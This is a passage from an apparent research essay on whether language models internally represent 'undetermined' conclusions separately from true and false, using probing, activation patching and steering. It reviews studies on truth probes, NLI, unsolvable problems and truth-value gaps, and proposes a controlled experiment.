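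A test of the override claim also has to track PROVED against DISPROVED on the settled items that Olmo wrongly labels UNKNOWN. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | PROVED against DISPROVED on these items | Score for UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| late override | the correct word leads in the middle layers | overtakes the correct word in the last layers |
| missed proof | the correct word never gains a clear lead | resembles the score on undetermined items |
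| naming the word | no particular pattern | rises by a similar amount for every label |

More than one of these could be true. For example, naming might raise UNKNOWN on every item but decide the answer only where the model had missed a proof.

Activation patching could then test whether the late layers cause the error. The test would take the last token's middle-layer activation from the prompt without UNKNOWN and insert it into the run on the prompt with UNKNOWN. If the answer changed to the correct label, that activation already contained the difference between the prompts that caused the error. If the answer stayed UNKNOWN, later layers must have brought in that difference from other tokens, as the override account requires.

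## Whether "undetermined" has an internal representation of its own

In Olmo, the score for UNKNOWN rises only in the last layers, but a model could represent a conclusion as undetermined well before it prepares that word. It might do so in at least three ways:

- One axis: the model has a single scale from false to true, and undetermined conclusions fall in the middle.
- Two signals: one signal appears when the model has proved a statement and another when it has refuted it. A conclusion is undetermined when both are absent.
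- A separate feature: some direction in the activations becomes active when the model finds that the premises leave the question open.

The two-signal idea resembles the pair of yes-or-no questions in Huang and colleagues' procedure, but it concerns a model's activations rather than its answers.

### Where "calm" would fall

The table gives idealised readings for the Anna puzzle, with 1 for a signal that is present and 0 for one that is absent.

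| Statement | One axis | Two signals (proved, refuted) | Separate feature (proved, refuted, undetermined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is busy | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Anna is short | −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Anna is calm | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| a statement both proved and refuted | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

The last row requires contradictory premises, which the definitions of the three labels excluded. On one axis, the evidence for and against such a statement cancels out, so it has the same position as "calm". Separate signals for the two kinds of evidence distinguish these cases. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) draws a similar distinction in natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. An annotator may choose "neutral" because there are no strong reasons either way or because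 there are strong reasons both ways.

Probes can only partly separate these hypotheses. If a researcher trains a probe on provable and refuted statements and applies it to "calm", the score should fall halfway between the two classes under all three hypotheses, because "calm" has neither the proved signal nor the refuted one. A halfway score is therefore not evidence for a single axis.

A probe trained to separate undetermined statements from all settled ones is more useful. If there is only a single axis, half the settled statements lie above the undetermined ones and half below, so the probe's AUROC would be 0.5. The probe could succeed if there are two signals, by checking that their sum is low, or if there is a separate feature, by reading it directly. Success would therefore count against the one-axis hypothesis but not decide between the other two. This reasoning applies only to probes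 that produce a single score. A three-way probe scores each label separately and picks the highest, so it can correctly label the middle of a single axis.

Subtracting a vector from the model's activations can separate the first hypothesis from the others. Let v be the average activation for provable statements minus the average for undetermined ones. Subtracting v once from the activation for "busy" moves it to where "calm" is, so the answer should change to "unknown" under every hypothesis. Subtracting v twice should give different answers. If the model uses one axis, the activation ends up at −1 and the answer should be "false". If it uses two signals, the activation ends up at (−1, 0), and with a separate feature it ends up at (−1, 0, 2). Neither contains a refutation signal, so the answer should stay "unknown".

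These tests have to use layers well before the output. The output head scores each word separately, so when a model is about to write "unknown", its activations near the output will favour that word whichever hypothesis is correct.

*Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a small network that compares the grammatical structure of two sentences and is designed to place their relationship on one axis. High similarity corresponds to entailment, low similarity to contradiction, and the range in between to neutral. Recall was 65% for neutral pairs, compared with 79% for entailment and 81% for contradiction. According to the paper, neutral pairs are harder because a middle value is a less distinctive target than an extreme, and because many of them require knowledge of the world.

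*THEIA* (2026) trained a network on three-valued logic (true, false and unknown). After the arithmetic stage, a probe could detect unknown values with 80% accuracy, but it could not separate true from false until the logic stage. However, the network receives "unknown" as a flag on its inputs, whereas a language model has to infer that "Anna is calm" is undetermined.

### Five kinds of "neither"

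Most studies of language models' activations test something other than logical undeterminedness.

| Notion | Example | Why neither "true" nor "false" fits |
|---|---|---|
| undetermined by the premises | "Anna is calm" | the premises fit both answers |
| absent from the model's knowledge | a claim about an invented city | the model has learned nothing about it |
| unsolvable | a mathematics problem with a necessary number removed | no answer follows, or the conditions conflict |
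| incoherent | "This sentence is false" | the statement cannot consistently be true or false |
| truth-value gap | "The hearts were red", when three of five were | the facts are complete but the sentence fits them only partly |

### Statements about invented things

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) comes closest to testing the three hypotheses directly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using roughly 22,700 short statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. The "neither" statements name invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," so they test for absence from the model's knowledge.

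Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as the case where the model's knowledge gives too little support to both a statement and its negation. But their method trains a separate probe to distinguish each class (true, false and neither) from the other two, then combines the scores. It did much better than probes trained only on true and false statements, which often labelled claims about invented things as confidently true or false. They conclude that language models have a third signal, distinct from both true and false.

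They also compared the directions that the is-true and is-false probes use. If both probes used a single axis, the directions would be opposite, and their effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the pair spans, would be close to 1. Averaged across models, the effective rank was 1.93 for their method and 1.73 for a more standard three-way probe.

This is evidence against a single truth axis, but the model's familiarity with names could also explain it. Suppose a model has one truth axis plus a signal for whether it recognises the names in a statement. True statements then lie at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1), and statements about invented things at (0, 0). The direction (1, 1) best separates true statements from the rest, and (−1, 1) best separates false ones. These directions are at right angles, even though the model has only one truth axis, with "neither" at its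 midpoint. The is-neither probe would also succeed, by detecting unfamiliar names.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened only on the is-true direction. They cut each statement off just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation along that direction. They measured how much more the shift affected the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for a probe based on the difference between the average true and false activations. The is-true direction therefore affects what the model writes. The untested is-neither direction could be a by-product that the model never uses.

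*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for a shared true–false axis, at least in larger models. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes worked on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe counted as working if its AUROC exceeded 0.5, which is a low bar. All the statements were true or false, so the experiment doesn't show where undetermined ones would lie.

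### Premises that leave a question open

In natural language inference (NLI), "neutral" usually means that the premise doesn't settle whether the second sentence is true. This is the closest notion to "undetermined" in logic, although NLI also relies on everyday knowledge. In a bachelor's thesis, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) trained three-way probes at every layer of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. The data was SICK, a set of 9,840 sentence pairs, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. In both models, the probes beat control probes by a wide margin in the middle and later layers, even for Olmo in Japanese, where the model's own answers were poor.

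A model can therefore contain information about entailment that does not appear in its answers. But a three-way probe can succeed using a single axis, and neutral pairs are easy to recognise by their wording. In the English data, the two sentences of a neutral pair share 36% of their words on average, compared with 61% for entailment and 66% for contradiction. A control probe guards against memorised labels, but it does not rule out that the probe relies on this difference in word overlap.

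#### A readout that moves when it should not

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied how added premises affect a truth probe. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them instruction-tuned. They used two datasets, SNLI and EntailmentBank. SNLI describes pictures that the model cannot see. For example, the premise might be that four children are playing in some water, and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions with supporting facts.

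For each hypothesis, they recorded the probe's score without a premise, p(h), and with the original premise, p(h; q). The difference between the two is the premise effect. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated one, q′, and calculated

error = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |p(h; q) − p(h)|.

An unrelated premise should not change the score, which would give an error of 0. An error of 1 means the unrelated premise moved the score as far as the real premise did. A second version of the test used premises whose letters had been replaced at random. The table gives average results for one type of probe, logistic regression, at its most accurate layer in Llama-2-7B.

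| Data | Probe training | Score when entailed | Score when contradicted | Error, unrelated premise | Error, scrambled premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | without premises | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| EntailmentBank | with premises | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SNLI | without premises | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| SNLI | with premises | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The probe's scores moved in the right direction when a premise supported or contradicted the hypothesis. But when the probe had been trained without premises, an irrelevant premise moved the score about as far as a relevant one. Training with premises reduced this effect but did not remove it.

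This matters for undetermined conclusions because their premises should not change the readout. "Anna is tall" has no bearing on whether she is calm. If adding it shifts the score for "calm" as much as adding "Anna is patient" would, the score is not a reliable measure of whether the premises settle the question. A shift towards "true" could be mistaken for a partial proof, and two undetermined statements could get very different scores because of unrelated details in their premises.

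Their scoring formula creates another difficulty. Each hypothesis appears twice, once described as correct and once as incorrect, and the final score is

p = ½(1 − p⁻ + p⁺),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for the two versions. The result is 0.5 whenever p⁺ and p⁻ are equal, whether both are 0, both are 0.5 or both are 1. A score of 0.5 therefore cannot distinguish a lack of support for either version from strong support for both, which is the distinction that separates one axis from two signals.

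Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the truth direction has a causal role. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations at the end of an affirmed premise towards "false". Scores for hypotheses that the premise entailed fell by up to about ten percentage points, and scores for contradicted hypotheses rose. A premise's position along this direction evidently influences how the model judges what follows from it.

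The intervention experiment measured a probe's score for the hypothesis rather than the model's final answer, and it included no undetermined hypotheses. If the intervention changed "Anna is kind" from true to false, the score for "Anna is busy" should fall, while the score for a statement unrelated to kindness should stay the same. Checking the unrelated statement would show whether the intervention lowers only the scores that logically depend on Anna being kind or lowers every score.

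### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for separate directions for whether a mathematics problem is solvable and whether the model treats it as solvable in its written response. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding contradictory information. Problems with missing information are similar to "Anna is calm", while those with contradictory information correspond to a statement that the premises both prove and refute. Because both kinds share the label "unsolvable", the results cannot separate the one-axis and two-signal hypotheses.

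One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the other predicted the verdict in the model's written reasoning, as judged by another language model. The last column gives the cosine between the probes' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Model | Layer | Solvability probe, AUROC | Verdict probe, AUROC | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 |
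| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 18 | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 18 | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 36 | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 36 | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 |

The directions overlap but are clearly different. Imperfect probes would make them look more different than they are, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, where the solvability probe was weak. The probes' responses to warnings also support the distinction. When the prompt warned that the problem might be unsolvable, the verdict probe's prediction changed while the solvability probe's did not on 19% to 35% of unsolvable problems, depending on the model. The reverse happened on 7% to 18%. Stronger warnings widened the gap. The warnings seem to have affected what the models wrote more than what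 could be decoded from their activations about the problem.

The selected layers are halfway through the Llama and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. But Xiros and colleagues used the same layer for both probes, so their results do not show whether a model detects that a problem is unsolvable before it prepares to output that. They also took activations from 20 tokens spread across the model's written reasoning. By then the model may already have written that a number is missing.

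Earlier causal results, which Xiros and colleagues summarise, are mixed. In a 2023 study of questions about a passage, Slobodkin and colleagues found directions that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and removing them made models worse at abstaining. A question that the passage cannot answer is close to a conclusion that the premises leave undetermined. In a 2025 study of mathematics problems, Sanyal and colleagues steered models along a solvability direction, and the final answers did not change. Xiros and colleagues report that steering along their own directions can improve abstention. Even a successful intervention would not show that models have a separate feature for "undetermined", because removing a direction that combines the proved and refuted signals would also remove the difference between settled and undetermined questions.

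### Paradoxes and half-true sentences

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical and logical cases, such as square circles and the liar paradox. The model had to classify each prompt as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It classified 55% correctly and labelled 58 of the 85 prompts paradoxical, including seven of the 12 underdetermined ones.

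A probe separated coherent prompts from all others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18 of 34, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used only prompt length. Lee kept all versions of a case together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a case from training. However, the prompts have no category for statements that are false but possible, so the result does not establish whether the model represents impossibility separately from falsehood. The probe also grouped underdetermined prompts with contradictions and paradoxes.

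Lee also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Two features had their highest average activity on the underdetermined prompts, as a separate feature for "undetermined" would. But Lee selected them from 16,384 features using the same 85 prompts, and describes them only as candidates. The 12 underdetermined prompts come from only three cases. One is whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, which is undetermined because of how we understand identity, not because a premise is missing.

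In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested sentences about groups that only partly fit a description. If three of five hearts are red, "the hearts were red" is not true, but many speakers would not accept "the hearts weren't red" either. Linguists call this a truth-value gap. Nakshbandi and colleagues offered the answer "neither" instead of "unknown" because no facts are missing.

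Seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were tested on 100 such scenarios. They answered "neither" to both sentences in 0% to 15% of scenarios, averaging 5%. Four of the seven most often answered "false" to both. The same models were almost perfect on sentences with "all" and on groups in which every member or no member fitted. Stating the rule in the prompt raised the rate of answering "neither" to both from 1% to 56% in Yi-1.5-9B, but lowered it from 2% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B, which then answered "false" to both in 99% of scenarios.

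These results cover only the models' answers. A model that answers "false" to both sentences may have no representation of the truth-value gap, or it may represent that neither sentence is fully true and still answer "false", as a closed-world reader does when a fact is missing. Probes would be needed to distinguish these cases. Even a clear internal signal for truth-value gaps would not show how models represent undetermined conclusions, because another fact could settle an undetermined conclusion but would not close a truth-value gap.

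### Which hypothesis the evidence favours

The one-axis hypothesis has the most evidence against it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the is-true and is-false directions were far from opposite in 16 models. Familiarity could explain this result, but then something other than the truth axis would identify "neither" statements. The hypothesis remains largely untested for logical conclusions about familiar names and traits.

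No experiment has shown whether models have a separate feature for "undetermined" or only signals for "proved" and "refuted", with "unknown" as the default when neither is present. For Anna-style puzzles, the two-signal account seems the better working hypothesis because it is simpler. A model needs both signals anyway to answer "true" and "false". However, the solvability studies suggest that models can also have a usable signal for "this has no answer", and a model trained on many unanswerable questions might well develop one for logic.

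The distinction between recognising that a question is open and saying so probably carries over to logic, because what probes recover differs from what models answer in several kinds of task. The specific directions may not carry over. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) cites work in which uncertainty probes transferred between similar datasets but failed when the task required a different type of reasoning. Layer numbers are even less likely to carry over, because a model can react to an invented city as soon as it reads the name but can rule out a proof only after applying the rules.

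### An experiment on one rule base

A suitable experiment would use all four rows of the first table while keeping the rules and the question the same. Suppose every puzzle states that Anna is kind and includes these rules:

- Kind people are helpful.
- People who are helpful and patient are calm.
- People who are helpful and strict are not calm.
- People who are helpful and punctual are tidy.
- People who are helpful and musical are not shy.

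Each version adds two facts about Anna and then asks whether she is calm.

| Added facts | Status of "Anna is calm" |
|---|---|
| punctual, musical | undetermined |
| patient, musical | provable |
| punctual, strict | refuted |
| patient, strict | both provable and refuted |

The four versions have the same length, and each allows two further conclusions once Anna is known to be helpful. Forward chaining takes the same number of rounds in every version. The researcher would create many such puzzles with different words in each role, record the activations at the last token, and average them for each version. The next step is to calculate

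u = undetermined + both − provable − refuted,

where each term is the average activation for that version. Each added fact appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any fixed effect of the words cancels out. With the idealised values in the first table, u is zero for one axis and for two signals. For a separate feature it is (0, 0, 1), which is the feature itself.

Subtracting v twice from provable items would then test the one-axis hypothesis, since only that hypothesis predicts "false". If the answers stay "unknown" and u is no larger than expected by chance, the result favours two signals. If u is clearly larger, it could contain a feature for undetermined conclusions or one that detects contradictory premises. Subtracting u from undetermined items would help to distinguish these possibilities. If u contains a feature for undetermined conclusions that the model uses,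 the subtraction should reduce "unknown" answers more than a random change of the same size does. Removing a contradiction detector should have no such effect, because it is not active on those items.

The researcher should sort the items by their correct labels, so that items the model wrongly answers "unknown" don't count as undetermined. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts items by the model's own answers instead, which suits its aim of studying what the model believes. The researcher can separately check the provable items that the model wrongly answered "unknown" for the proved signal.

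All versions must share the same instructions and layout. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated deductive, inductive and other reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy at one layer, but differences in format explained the entire result, and interventions showed no link to how the model reasoned.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, train a probe to separate true from not-true statements and measure how its boundary shifts when the working definition of truth changes. A similar test would change how the Anna puzzles treat missing information, from an open to a closed world. This would show whether u reflects the outcome of the derivation or only the word "unknown".
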